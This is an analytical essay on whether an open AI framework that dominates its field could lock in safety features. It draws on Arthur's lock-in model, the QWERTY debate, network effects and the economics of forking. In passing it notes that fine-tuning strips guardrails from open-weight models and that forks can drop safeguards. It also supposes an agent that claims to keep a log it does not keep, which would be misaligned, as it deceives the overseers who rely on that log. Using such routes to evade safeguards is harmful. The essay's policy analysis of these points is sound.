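# Can a dominant open framework lock safety properties into the AI ecosystem?

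## The proposal and what it would have to show

Open-source software has published source code that anyone may use, change and redistribute. AI developers rely on a lot of it. Many also start from open-weight models, whose developers have published the trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify the models. Here, a framework is any shared software, specification or model on which other people build AI systems.

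One framework sometimes comes to dominate a field. Advocates of open AI like to cite Linux, the free operating system. The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the AI Race* says that Android (on roughly 70 percent of smartphones), Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, and all of the world's top 500 supercomputers use Linux. It also notes that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told the story of Linux when promoting open AI. A specification that prevails because most people use it, whether or not any authority requires it, is a de facto standard.

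The proposal is that safety could spread by the same route. If most AI systems were built on one open framework, its developers could include a safeguard, such as a log of everything the system does or a refusal to help make weapons. Everyone who adopted the framework would get the safeguard, and the difficulty of switching to something else would keep it in place. No law or treaty would be necessary. The obvious problem is that an open licence also lets anyone remove the safeguard.

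### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the argument needs each of these to be true:

1. One open framework becomes dominant.
2. Its main version, the one its maintainers publish, includes a safety feature.
3. The people who adopt the framework keep the feature.
4. The feature reduces harm.
5. All of this lasts as the technology changes.

The argument needs all five steps to hold, so moderate confidence in each leaves little confidence in the whole. As an illustration only, if each step had a 70 percent chance of holding given that the earlier ones did, the full argument would have about a 17 percent chance of holding (0.7⁵).

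Dominance depends on lock-in, in which adopters keep choosing a technology because others already use it, even if another would serve them better. Economists, most notably W. Brian Arthur, have modelled how this happens. The safeguard's survival depends on feature retention, which means that adopters keep it switched on and intact. Lock-in does not guarantee feature retention, though the two are easily confused. A company may be locked in to a framework because its staff know it and its other tools depend on it, and still delete a content filter in an afternoon.

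A company can drop a safeguard from an open framework by making a fork, a separately maintained, changed copy. A compatible fork still works with the original's users and tools, so the company keeps most of the benefits that locked it in. What it loses depends on whether the safeguard acts only inside the company's own system, sends a request that others may ignore, is something other systems require before they connect, or is a condition for getting something a third party controls.

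The first two steps can also conflict. *Building Trust* (2024) suggests that safety tools could spread as they mature, much as encrypted web connections spread once website owners could easily get free certificates. But it also warns that making a model safer may mean limiting what it can do, and that an industry in a hurry may reject that tradeoff. If a safeguard reduces performance, a rival framework without it could attract users before they are locked in.

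### The layers at which a framework can dominate

An AI system has several layers, and a framework can dominate one without touching the others.

- Model weights. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model, it became within days the most-liked model ever on Hugging Face, and developers made thousands of variants, according to VentureBeat's *Why open source AI became an American national priority*.
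- Software library, the code with which developers load, train and run models. *Engineering Risk-Aware, Security-by-Design Frameworks for Assurance of Large-Scale Autonomous AI Models* (2025) gives Hugging Face's Transformers as a platform that lowered the barrier to entry for researchers, startups and hobbyists.
- Agent software, which sets goals, keeps memory and chooses actions. OpenCog, an open-source project described below, belongs here, though it never came near dominance.
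- Communication protocol, the rules by which agents exchange messages with tools and with each other. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is the most widely used open protocol for connecting agents to tools and data.
- Distribution site, where developers publish and download models. Hugging Face, the company behind Transformers, also runs such a site.

A safeguard works only at the layer where it is applied. A protocol can require an agent to identify itself, but it can't control what a model explains to someone running that model alone on a laptop. Having several layers also makes it easy to claim dominance too loosely. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* reports Mozilla's finding that 79 percent of developers now build with open models. Those models come from competing makers, however, and the first step requires a single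 dominant framework.

### What Goertzel and Pitt claimed for OpenCog

The idea that an open project might tilt AI toward safety is older than today's models. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Ben Goertzel had co-founded OpenCog in 2008 to build AGI in the open. Goertzel and Pitt used "Friendly", a term from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, for an AGI that acts with human benefit in mind. They thought no one could guarantee this, but proposed nine ways to improve the odds. Three of these come close to the lock-in idea.

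One of Goertzel and Pitt's suggestions is to give the system stable goals. The designers set a few top goals, the system derives subgoals from them, and a significant part of its activity explicitly serves those goals. To make a top goal hard to lose, they suggest embedding it in a network of related concepts, which might keep steering behaviour in much the same direction even if the goal disappeared. This helps guard against drift in a running system, but it does much less to stop someone with the source code from writing different top goals before the system starts.

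Another approach is to rely on a large majority of well-behaved nodes. Goertzel and Pitt imagine OpenCog running across many volunteers' machines, and they worry that some volunteers would feed it corrupting knowledge. They point to Bitcoin and to BitTorrent, a file-sharing network whose client programs guard against "leechers" who take without contributing. Such networks stay healthy as long as most nodes behave as the original design intended, and in a very large network one person has little chance of taking over enough nodes to change that. They also borrow the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's idea that a society of AGIs with similar ethics could correct a member that went wrong, but they admit that this fails if one member suddenly becomes far more intelligent than the rest. These safeguards protect a network from bad members, but they don't constrain someone who copies the code and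 runs it outside the network.

Goertzel and Pitt's last suggestion is to start early. They argue that progress is slow when computers are slow and tools are poor, which leaves time for ethical theory to keep up, and that the same work begun ten or twenty years later would move faster and be harder to steer. They do not say that the first framework will capture the market.

They accept that terrorists or other "malevolent agents" could fork an open project and turn it into something highly destructive. They reply that terrorists have so far made little use of the dangerous knowledge already in public, apparently because people with the necessary engineering skill seldom join them, but add that nobody can estimate how far this protection extends. Later in the paper they imagine two teams working from separate forks of the same codebase. One builds an "AGI Nanny", a system that would hold back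 dangerous development until people understood it better, while the other rushes toward a self-improving AGI, so the shared framework does not determine whether development is safe in that scenario.

The 2012 paper proposes a safety feature for the main version of OpenCog and gives some reasons to think it would help. It doesn't explain how OpenCog would come to dominate or why people who copied it would keep its goals unchanged. The paper calls its preference for open development an intuition. Goertzel later recalled a firmer position, writing in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) that the paper had concluded that the benefits of openness outweigh the risks.

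OpenCog did not get past the first step. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) quotes Goertzel as saying that the project had "pretty much failed" to build a large community. He blames software that was hard to use, a lack of impressive demonstrations and the unpopularity of AGI at the time. OpenCog's successor, Hyperon, is mostly a rewrite from the ground up. This matters for the fifth step too, because even the people most attached to a framework may discard its code when the technology changes, and someone must then choose to rebuild each safeguard.

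### Who makes the full argument

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who later campaigned with Goertzel for transparent AI, made an earlier case for openness that also doesn't show it would lock in safety. His *Open Source AI* (2008) argues that the people who design superhuman AI act on behalf of all humanity whether they like it or not, and that transparency is the standard protection against agents who serve themselves. An open design also lets many people search for errors. Hibbard grants that malicious or incompetent people could use it to build harmful AIs. He answers that benign and competent people must outcompete them, and that the winners' AIs should then work to prevent harmful ones. He expects democratic governments to win this competition because they have the most resources. His argument therefore relies on those resources, rather than the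 open design, to keep careful builders ahead.

Goertzel supplied a mechanism for that in 2026. By then he had spent years on SingularityNET, which *The crusade against the oligopolies* describes as a protocol for connecting AI agents in a network that nobody owns. *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* comes nearer to the full five steps than anything he or Hibbard had written earlier. It concedes at once that ordinary open weights are "trivially forkable", because anyone can download them, train away the safety conditioning and run the result. Goertzel's proposed system would run Hyperon on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Most of the system's value would lie in the live network, which would include constantly updated shared knowledge, a market of cooperating agents and records of who is trustworthy. A defector could copy the code but not the live network, and the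 copy would fall further behind as more participants made the network improve faster. Participants would therefore keep the safeguards, which include reasoning that people can inspect and limits on what the collective may do, because abandoning them would mean leaving the network.

Goertzel's argument from increasing returns links dominance to retention, but it is about a proposed design. He offers no adoption figures, and the blockchain was still being rolled out when he wrote. He acknowledges that a state might rebuild enough of the network's advantages outside it, and that wealthy participants might capture its governance, a problem he calls unsolved. He also acknowledges that a small group might need only a fraction of the network's intelligence to do something irreversible.

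A sequel, Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, tries to make copying itself difficult. The component he would protect decides which step of reasoning the system takes next. The network would split it into encrypted shares on many machines, which would compute each decision together without ever assembling the whole. Write Cap(W) for what the live network W can do, Fork(W) for the most that an adversary with a given budget and a given time could extract and run alone, and θ for the level at which a detached system becomes capable of catastrophe. The design succeeds if

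Fork(W) < θ < Cap(W).

Goertzel lists several ways this protection could fail. An adversary could train an imitation by watching the network's outputs for long enough, or create enough false identities to control the vote. Authorised users could ask for something harmful. A young network would not yet be protected, because it would not have accumulated the shared learning that makes leaving unattractive. He gives little weight to the loss of openness. A component that nobody can copy is not open in the ordinary sense, so the version of the argument that best answers the forking problem does so by closing the most important part.

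### Those who reject open development on safety grounds

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote the best-known early attack on openness in AI, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), when OpenAI launched with a promise to be open. He imagines a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who does not bother. If Dr. Good publishes her work, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while she is still testing, so the least careful person decides when the AI is first used. Alexander limits this claim to a world in which AI leaps quickly past human ability and is hard to control. If progress is slow and control is easy, he thinks openness makes sense. Hibbard expected gradual progress, which explains much of their disagreement.

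The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) makes a more general argument for a similar worry. Shared code brings competitors closer together, he argues, so a leader can no longer keep its lead if it pauses for six months of safety work or accepts a safeguard that slows the system down. With enough competitors near the front, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards. He also notes that laboratories building on the same code may all inherit the same flaw in control. This counts directly against the lock-in proposal, because a dominant framework would spread mistakes as efficiently as protections. Bostrom still favours some kinds of openness, such as sharing safety techniques and letting outsiders contribute to safety work.

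Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the US Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path", according to Tech Policy Press. An open letter on open-weight models published by Microsoft (2026) argues that a broad community can find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, whereas a few closed providers become single points of failure. Both may be right, because a community can find a fix without being able to get everyone to run it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) opposes restricting access but accepts that fine-tuning, a short round of further training, removes a model's guardrails with very little computing. It treats those guardrails as one layer of protection among several. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) supports openness where someone can monitor misuse and respond to it, which is hardest once the weights are on other people's machines.

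### Coverage and weakest-link harm

The retention needed depends on the harm. Coverage is the share of deployed systems in which a safety feature is present and working. Some harms fall steadily as coverage rises. On BitTorrent, for example, each leecher takes a little from the network, and each additional client that guards against leechers reduces what they can take. Leaks of customers' data by careless AI agents would follow the same pattern. With N systems, coverage c and an average harm h from each unprotected system, total harm is N(1 − c)h, so halving the number of unprotected systems halves the harm.

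Weakest-link harm is harm that a single system without the safeguard can cause. Bostrom's example is an engineered microorganism that is cheap to make and prohibitively expensive to defend against. Goertzel's example is a group that uses a weaker AI than the main network's to design a pathogen and waits out the deaths in a bunker. If a share c of N systems has the safeguard, and each of the others has an independent chance p of causing the disaster, the chance that it happens is 1 − (1 − p)^(N(1 − c)).

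The figures below are illustrative, not estimates. They are based on the assumptions that there are 10,000 systems and that, each year, an unprotected system has a 10% chance of leaking data and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe.

| Coverage | Unprotected systems | Expected data leaks per year | Chance of catastrophe per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 1,000 | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 100 | nearly 100% |
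| 99% | 100 | 10 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 1 | 10% |

A framework that brought coverage to 90 percent would prevent nine leaks in ten but do almost nothing to prevent the catastrophe. The real situation is probably worse than the table suggests, because the table assumes that the unprotected systems are a random sample. People who intend harm have the strongest reason to remove a safeguard, so the last few systems without it are likely to include the most dangerous ones.

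## How one technology comes to dominate: the economic models

High coverage needs a framework that nearly everyone uses, so the proposal depends on markets sometimes settling on a single technology. Economists explain this with increasing returns to adoption: a technology becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. For example, a popular tool has more add-ons, more trained staff and more people reporting its faults. In 1890 the economist Alfred Marshall speculated that such a market would go to whichever firm got a good start, but he couldn't say which firm that would be. W. Brian Arthur addressed this by treating the order in which customers arrive as random and working out the consequences.

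### Arthur's model

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, choose when their old equipment wears out, and keep what they chose for good. There are two equally common types of buyer. R-agents naturally prefer A and S-agents naturally prefer B, but both also care how many people have already chosen each. If n_A people have chosen A and n_B have chosen B, the payoffs are:

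| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R-agent | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S-agent | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here a_R is larger than b_R, and b_S is larger than a_S. The numbers r and s are the value each earlier adopter adds, so they are positive when returns are increasing.

Only A's lead, d = n_A − n_B, affects the choice. An S-agent gives up B for A when a_S + s·n_A exceeds b_S + s·n_B, which rearranges to

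d > (b_S − a_S)/s.

In the same way, an R-agent gives up A for B when

d < −(a_R − b_R)/r.

The top of each fraction is the strength of a buyer's natural preference, and the bottom is how much the buyer benefits from one more user. The two thresholds are therefore further apart when preferences are stronger and closer together when popularity brings larger benefits.

Between the thresholds, R-agents choose A and S-agents choose B. The next buyer is equally likely to be either type, so the lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one. This is a fair random walk, which is certain to reach one of the two thresholds eventually. After that, both types choose the leader. Each new choice lengthens the lead and gives the next buyer more reason to choose the same technology, so the market is locked in.

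Increasing returns cause this. If r and s are negative, as with hydroelectric dams when the best sites go first, a lead makes the leader less attractive. The thresholds then push the walk back toward the middle, and the two technologies end up with about half the market each. If r and s are zero, buyers follow their own preferences, and the shares again approach half.

Arthur found four properties of markets with increasing returns. The first is that they can be inefficient, because the winning technology may serve everyone worse than the losing one would have. He showed this with a version of his model in which all buyers are alike, which the economic historian Douglas Puffert reproduces. Technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while technology B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. After 30 adoptions either would be worth 13, and after 90 B would be worth 31 and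 A only 19. But the first buyer compares 10 with 4 and takes A, the second compares 10.1 with 4 and does the same, and nobody starts on B. A framework with safety tools that were clumsy at first but improved quickly with use could lose to a rival in the same way.

Another property is inflexibility. Early on, a small subsidy or tax can change which technology wins, but after lock-in the leader's advantage grows with every adoption and a small payment no longer changes anyone's choice. Arthur advised a government with a clear favourite to intervene on its behalf at the outset. The outcome is also unpredictable, in that an observer who knows all the payoffs but not the order in which buyers will arrive can predict that one technology will take the market and calculate the odds, but can't predict which one. Finally, the result depends on small events. The same buyers arriving in a different order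 can produce a different winner, whereas under constant or diminishing returns such accidents average out.

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, added that lock-in can become more likely when buyers anticipate each other's choices. But lock-in isn't inevitable, even when a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. According to the 1983 paper, two technologies can share a market indefinitely if the benefits of further adoption level off. This may well be true of some software, where the ten-thousandth user adds much less benefit than the tenth.

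### What a costly safeguard does to the odds

To illustrate the effect of a safety feature with numbers, suppose R-agents value A at 10 and B at 8 before anyone has adopted either, S-agents value A at 8 and B at 10, and each adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. An indifferent agent chooses the technology with more adopters. An S-agent then gives up B once A leads by 2/0.1 = 20 adoptions, and an R-agent gives up A once B leads by 20. Each technology wins half the time. The lead follows a fair random walk until it reaches one of these limits. The average number of steps is the product of the starting distances to the two limits, so lock-in takes 20 × 20 = 400 adoptions on average.

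Now suppose A's developers add a safeguard that costs every user 1, perhaps because it slows the system down or refuses some requests. A is now worth 9 to R-agents and 7 to S-agents. A needs a lead of (10 − 7)/0.1 = 30 to win over the S-agents, while B needs a lead of only (9 − 8)/0.1 = 10 to win over the R-agents. If p is A's chance of winning, the fairness of the walk means that its average final position must equal its starting point, zero:

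30p − 10(1 − p) = 0, so p = 25%.

Other costs work out as follows.

| Cost of the safeguard to each user | Lead A needs | Lead B needs | A's chance of winning | Average adoptions before lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 400 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 15 | 37.5% | 375 |
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 25% | 300 |
| 1.5 | 35 | 5 | 12.5% | 175 |

If the safeguard lowers A's value to users by more than 2, even R-agents prefer B, so no one ever adopts A. If customers instead want the safeguard and it adds 1 to A's value for everyone, A's chance of dominating rises to 75 percent.

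A's developers could make up for the cost of a safeguard in other ways. If the cost is 1, a head start of ten users makes the contest even again, because A is then 20 adoptions from either threshold. Wider appeal helps more. If 55 percent of buyers are R-agents instead of half, the walk drifts in A's favour, and the formula for unequal shares in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives A a 98 percent chance of winning without the safeguard and 87 percent with it. So a framework that already appeals to slightly more buyers would probably still win with a safeguard that would probably make it lose if buyers were evenly split.

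Timing also matters. Suppose A omits the safeguard until it leads by 100. A's network advantage is then worth 10 to each new buyer, so the safeguard could reduce A's value to buyers by up to 8 before new S-agents would choose B. On these numbers, the best plan is to win first and add safety later, but that relies on the developers keeping their word when no competitor is pressing them to. Each of Arthur's buyers also keeps the version they chose, so a late safeguard would reach only later buyers unless earlier ones accepted an update. And B may not be the only alternative, because a compatible fork of A could drop the safeguard and keep the network.

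### QWERTY and its critics

Economists have argued most over the case of the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys by trial and error so that the metal typebars would jam less often. Remington began making his machine in 1873. It sold slowly, and David estimates that the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rivals soon found ways to avoid typebars, and some offered a more sensible keyboard. Yet the industry was converging on QWERTY by the mid-1890s, just as the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

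David attributes QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which teachers developed in the late 1880s on Remington's keyboard. A machine was useful only with a typist who had memorised its layout. More QWERTY typists gave offices more reason to buy QWERTY machines, and more QWERTY machines gave people more reason to learn the layout. Retraining typists was expensive, whereas manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so manufacturers adopted QWERTY. August Dvorak later patented a keyboard for faster typing, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s suggested that retraining on it would pay for itself within ten days, but hardly anyone switched. David concluded that the market had standardised on "the wrong system".

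Lock-in preserved the keyboard layout, which typists had learned, but manufacturers still replaced the mechanism that had made the layout necessary. Similarly, a company can keep using a framework and delete its content filter.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis tracked down the Navy study and summarised their findings in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). The 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard gained 75 percent in speed, against 28 percent for 18 typists who trained further on QWERTY. But the Navy's report measured the two groups differently. It averaged the QWERTY group's first four tests and last four tests, and averaging the early tests alone cut that group's measured gain by almost half. Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, reportedly ran the experiment. In a more careful test for the General Services Administration in the 1950s,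 ten government typists needed more than 25 days of four-hour sessions on the Dvorak layout to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who practised on QWERTY.

Liebowitz and Margolis also attacked the theory. They argued that models like Arthur's leave out entrepreneurs, who make money by getting people out of bad standards. A typewriter company with a better keyboard, for example, could have trained typists itself. In a 1995 article, which Puffert describes, they applied this argument to Arthur's example of identical buyers. If technology B will eventually be worth far more than technology A, B's owner can sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. An inferior technology should therefore last only if people fail to foresee the better one's value, or if organising a change costs more than it gains. Laboratory evidence is consistent with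 this. In 2009, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested whether participants would stay with an inferior product and found no cases of it, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). However, a laboratory market can't easily reproduce years of training or an industry's equipment.

Puffert thinks Liebowitz and Margolis were right that retraining wouldn't have paid. He adds that they never answered David's claim about who taught touch typing, and he cites an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10 percent less efficient than the alternatives. QWERTY is therefore good evidence that a standard can last more than a century, but much weaker evidence that a standard far worse than its alternatives can.

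The safety proposal needs persistence, but the critics' argument still limits it. A safeguard is a defect to users who don't want it. If markets abandon an inferior technology whenever the gain is worth the trouble, an unwanted safeguard can survive only while living with it is less trouble for users than escaping it.

### Expectations and excess inertia

In Arthur's model, buyers look at past adoptions. In Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro's 1985 article on what they called network externalities, buyers look ahead to how large each network will become. A network effect is the benefit that each user gets from the number of other users, as with telephones. Because buyers care about the future size of the network, a system can win merely because they expect it to, a point for which David cites an early version of the article. Similarly, Puffert reports research showing that suppliers and distributors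 in the video recorder market increasingly backed VHS over Betamax because they saw others doing so and concluded that it would win. A few large AI companies announcing support for a protocol could have the same effect before many developers had used it.

Katz and Shapiro also found that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to resist making their products compatible with others, while smaller firms want compatibility. So the developers of a leading framework could strengthen lock-in by making the framework hard to connect to others, although an open licence limits how far they can go.

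Also in 1985, Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied whether firms that share a standard will switch when a better one appears. If every firm knows that all would gain by switching, they switch, because the first can count on the rest to follow. If they are unsure of each other's preferences, each may wait for another to start, and they can all keep the old standard even though all would be better off switching. Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia. Jonathan Cave, an economist at RAND Europe and the University of Warwick, lists their article among the works that first showed lock-in to be possible.

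*QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* (1995) explains that a firm that switches standards alone pays the cost of switching and also loses the benefits of using what everyone else uses. Suppose 100 firms each gain 0.1 from every other firm on the same standard, and a new standard is better by 3 but costs 1 to adopt. If all the firms switched together, each would gain 2, but a firm that switched alone would also lose 9.9 in network benefits. Switching becomes worthwhile for a firm only after 40 of the other 99 have switched.

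Britain's railways had a problem of this kind with their small coal wagons. Puffert cites estimates suggesting that larger wagons, owned and run by the railways, would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. But the railways would have saved little until a large share of the wagons had been replaced. The collieries owned many of them, and regulation required the railways to carry the old wagons or compensate their owners. The small wagons stayed in use until the government nationalised the coal industry and the railways after the Second World War.

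Excess inertia would help a safe framework that was already dominant, because users who disliked its safeguards would each wait for the others to leave. It would protect a dominant unsafe framework equally well. The error can also favor a new technology. In a 1986 article, Farrell and Saloner described excess momentum, in which new users rush to the new technology and strand those who depend on the old one.

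### Where AI developers differ from Arthur's buyers

Arthur's buyers choose once, nobody owns or promotes the technologies, and nobody can use both. All of this is doubtful for AI.

In Arthur's model, users choose once and never leave, so the leading technology's lead can grow without limit. If users can choose again, only current users count, which limits the advantage of popularity. In a market of 100 users, where each user adds 0.1 to a technology's value for the others, that advantage can never exceed about 10. A rival that was better by more than that, after subtracting switching costs, would win users over one by one, without their having to coordinate.

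New AI models are often much better than their predecessors, and developers adopt them quickly. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) followed daily usage from January to April 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can call hundreds of language models through one standard interface. Use of a new model jumped on release and settled within a few weeks. But developers also showed some loyalty. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it took users mainly from the previous Claude Sonnet and not visibly from competitors. It also remained heavily used even when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was cheaper and scored higher on a coding test. Fradkin could not tell whether the loyalty came from habit, better integration with coding tools or qualities that benchmarks miss.

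The loyalty had limits. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models, whose weights their developers keep private, handled about 80 percent of the text on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with $0.23 for open models. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading US laboratories handled only 23 percent of the text. The two figures cover slightly different groups, but such a large change in about a year is hard to reconcile with lock-in at the level of model weights.

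OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to switch, though. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes them as developers who want that option, and expects large companies that have tested and approved a particular setup to switch more slowly. Figures in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) support this. Only 11 percent of enterprise teams changed their model provider in a year, while 66 percent upgraded to a newer model from the same provider. Yet Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on language models rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 40 percent in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50 to 27 percent. Companies seldom replaced a provider, but they added new ones and total spending grew, so a leader can lose its position without losing many customers.

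Arthur's second assumption, that nobody promotes the technologies, also fails, because large companies back many open frameworks. Sponsorship could help a safeguard. In the illustration, a sponsor that gave A's users free support or computing worth 1 each would offset the safeguard's disadvantage and restore even odds. But B's sponsor could do the same, and the outcome would then depend on which sponsor was willing to spend more.

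The last assumption matters most. A converter lets users of one standard work with another, which reduces the advantage of the larger network. David mentions an early example, a switch on the Apple IIc computer that changed its keyboard from QWERTY to Dvorak's layout. Suppose that a user of A gets a fraction q of the usual benefit from each user of B, and vice versa. In the illustration, the lead that either side needs then grows from 20 to 20/(1 − q). When q is 0.9, the required lead is 200, and lock-in takes 40,000 adoptions on average instead of 400. With a perfect converter, lock-in never happens, and buyers follow their own preferences. The safeguard that costs 1 still leaves A with a 25 percent chance of winning whenever q is below 1, but the contest lasts so long that the technology may change before either side wins.

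AI developers have many converters, such as OpenRouter's standard interface. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, can also serve as one, because developers using AutoGen, a rival toolkit, can switch between models through LangChain without changing AutoGen's own code. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives that example and covers 1,575 agent projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, where more than 100 open-source agent frameworks were available. Among the quarter of projects with the most stars from users, 96 percent combined two or more frameworks. That figure probably depends on a broad definition of a framework, because the ten leading ones appear only 199 times across all the projects. LangChain appeared most often, 105 times against 26 for the next, but developers who use it may use other frameworks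 too.

Economists call the use of several competing products at once multi-homing. It reduces safety coverage even where one framework leads. If a company runs some of its agents through a framework that logs every action and the rest through one that doesn't, it counts as an adopter of the safe framework, but the log doesn't include everything its agents do.

Developers still face switching costs. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) points out that an agent written for LangChain depends on LangChain's code structure, so moving it to another framework can mean rewriting it. Safety rules are often scattered through the same code, and a developer who moves has to find and rebuild them. The paper proposes a common format for describing agents, separate from any framework. If developers adopted it, frameworks would be easier to leave, but safety rules would also be easier to carry along.

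Arthur's model fits communication protocols better than it fits model weights or agent software. Two agents can't exchange messages unless they share a protocol or have a converter between them, so each new user directly benefits the others, as happened when the internet's TCP/IP protocols beat the official OSI standards. These network effects also don't depend on which model is currently best. A safeguard has the best chance of spreading through lock-in at the protocol layer, though there it can govern only what passes between systems.

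## When a safety feature survives forking: an economic analysis

Lock-in protects a framework against rivals that can't use its network, but a compatible fork can use it.

Suppose that technology A in the illustration now has 150 users and B has 50, and that each user still adds 0.1 to a technology's value. An S-agent naturally prefers B, but A is worth 8 + 15 = 23 to them and B only 10 + 5 = 15, so they choose A by a margin of 8. If A's developers add a safeguard that lowers A's value to each user by 2, the margin shrinks to 6 and nobody leaves for B. But an S-agent may be able to use a fork of A that lacks the safeguard.

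| Option for an S-agent | Value before network | Network value | Cost of safeguard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with the safeguard | 8 | 15 | 2 | 21 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| New fork of A, incompatible | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| New fork of A, compatible | 8 | 15 | 0 | 23 |

The incompatible fork is the worst choice because it starts with no users. The compatible fork is the best, and would still be the best if the safeguard cost only 0.1. Because A is popular, its developers can impose a cost of up to 8 on S-agents whose only alternative is B, but they can't impose any cost on S-agents who can switch to a free, compatible fork.

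### The retention condition

Real forks cost something to run, and other people may refuse to deal with them. As a simple model, an adopter keeps a safety feature if

c ≤ F + λV + P.

Here c is the feature's net cost to the adopter. F is the cost of running a fork and keeping it up to date. V is the value of the network, and λ is the share of that value the adopter loses because others refuse to connect to the fork. P is the expected penalty, which is the chance that someone detects the removal multiplied by what the adopter would then lose.

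In the illustration, V is 15 and c is 2. If a fork costs nothing to run and there are no penalties, the feature survives only if λ is at least 2/15, or 13.3 percent. Since each user adds the same value, at least 20 of the 150 users must refuse to connect to the fork. If running the fork costs each adopter 1, ten refusals are enough.

Adopters can share the cost of a fork. If upkeep costs 60 a year, a company that forks alone pays all of it, but 100 companies sharing one fork pay 0.6 each. A volunteer may even maintain it for free. Later users then only have to find the fork, decide whether its maintainers will keep it going and switch their software over. *A first look at an emerging model of community organizations* (2020) lists these costs. F therefore depends mostly on how cheaply someone willing to publish a fork can maintain it.

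Adopters can also leave together. If 131 of the 150 users move to the fork at once, each loses contact with only the 19 who stay, giving up 1.9 in network value to save 2. A safeguard that no company would gain from dropping alone might therefore disappear if the largest companies agreed to drop it.

The cost c also varies among adopters. It is highest for people who intend harm, and they may not need the network at all, so refusals and penalties that keep nearly everyone else compliant may not stop them.

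### Four kinds of feature

The retention condition gives very different results for different safeguards, depending on what happens when an adopter removes them.

| Kind of feature | Example in AI | What an adopter loses by removing or ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Local | A content filter on the adopter's own server | The trouble of changing the software |
| Signal | A request that AI agents leave a website alone | Usually nothing |
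| Mutually enforced | Proof of identity that other agents demand before they connect | Contact with everyone who demands it |
| Gated | A logging rule for agents listed in an app store | The listing, if the store finds out |

A local feature acts only inside the adopter's own system, so λ is zero and there is usually no penalty. It survives if c is no more than F. A safeguard may meet this condition if c is small or customers want it, since many adopters never change a default that doesn't bother them. A filter that blocks something an adopter badly wants to do won't meet it. The safety training in an open-weight model is also local, because the model runs just as well on a laptop without it.

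A signal is a request that works only if the recipient honours it. One example was Do Not Track, a browser setting for asking websites not to track users across the web. The sender has little reason to remove a signal, so it may stay in the software indefinitely. But obeying it burdens the recipient, who loses nothing by ignoring it. Counting the systems that send a signal therefore overstates its coverage.

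A mutually enforced feature can survive even if it is expensive, because other parties refuse to connect without it. This works only if they can tell when it is missing. Enterprise Transport Security, a variant of the web's encryption protocol, dropped one of the protocol's protections and still worked with ordinary browsers. Similarly, an agent could claim to keep a log without keeping one.

They must also want to enforce it. In the illustration, a user who refuses to connect to forks loses 0.1 for each fork user, or 1 when there are ten fork users and 10 when there are a hundred. A safeguard that everyone has had from the beginning is therefore much easier to enforce than one added after the network has grown. This is a reason to put safeguards into a protocol early, and it counts against the plan of winning the market first and adding safety later.

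A gated feature is one that an adopter must keep to get something a third party controls, such as a certificate, a trademark or a listing. If a listing is worth 10 to an adopter and a safeguard costs 2 to keep, the listing protects the safeguard only if the gatekeeper has at least a 20 percent chance of noticing its removal and would then withdraw the listing. Gating therefore requires paid inspectors as well as rules.

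### Features that users would miss

Some safeguards are hard to separate from something the adopter wants. For instance, a developer may need an agent's log to find out why the agent failed. If the log's storage and speed overhead is 2 and its debugging benefit is 3, c is −1, and even a free fork without the log would not appeal to the developer.

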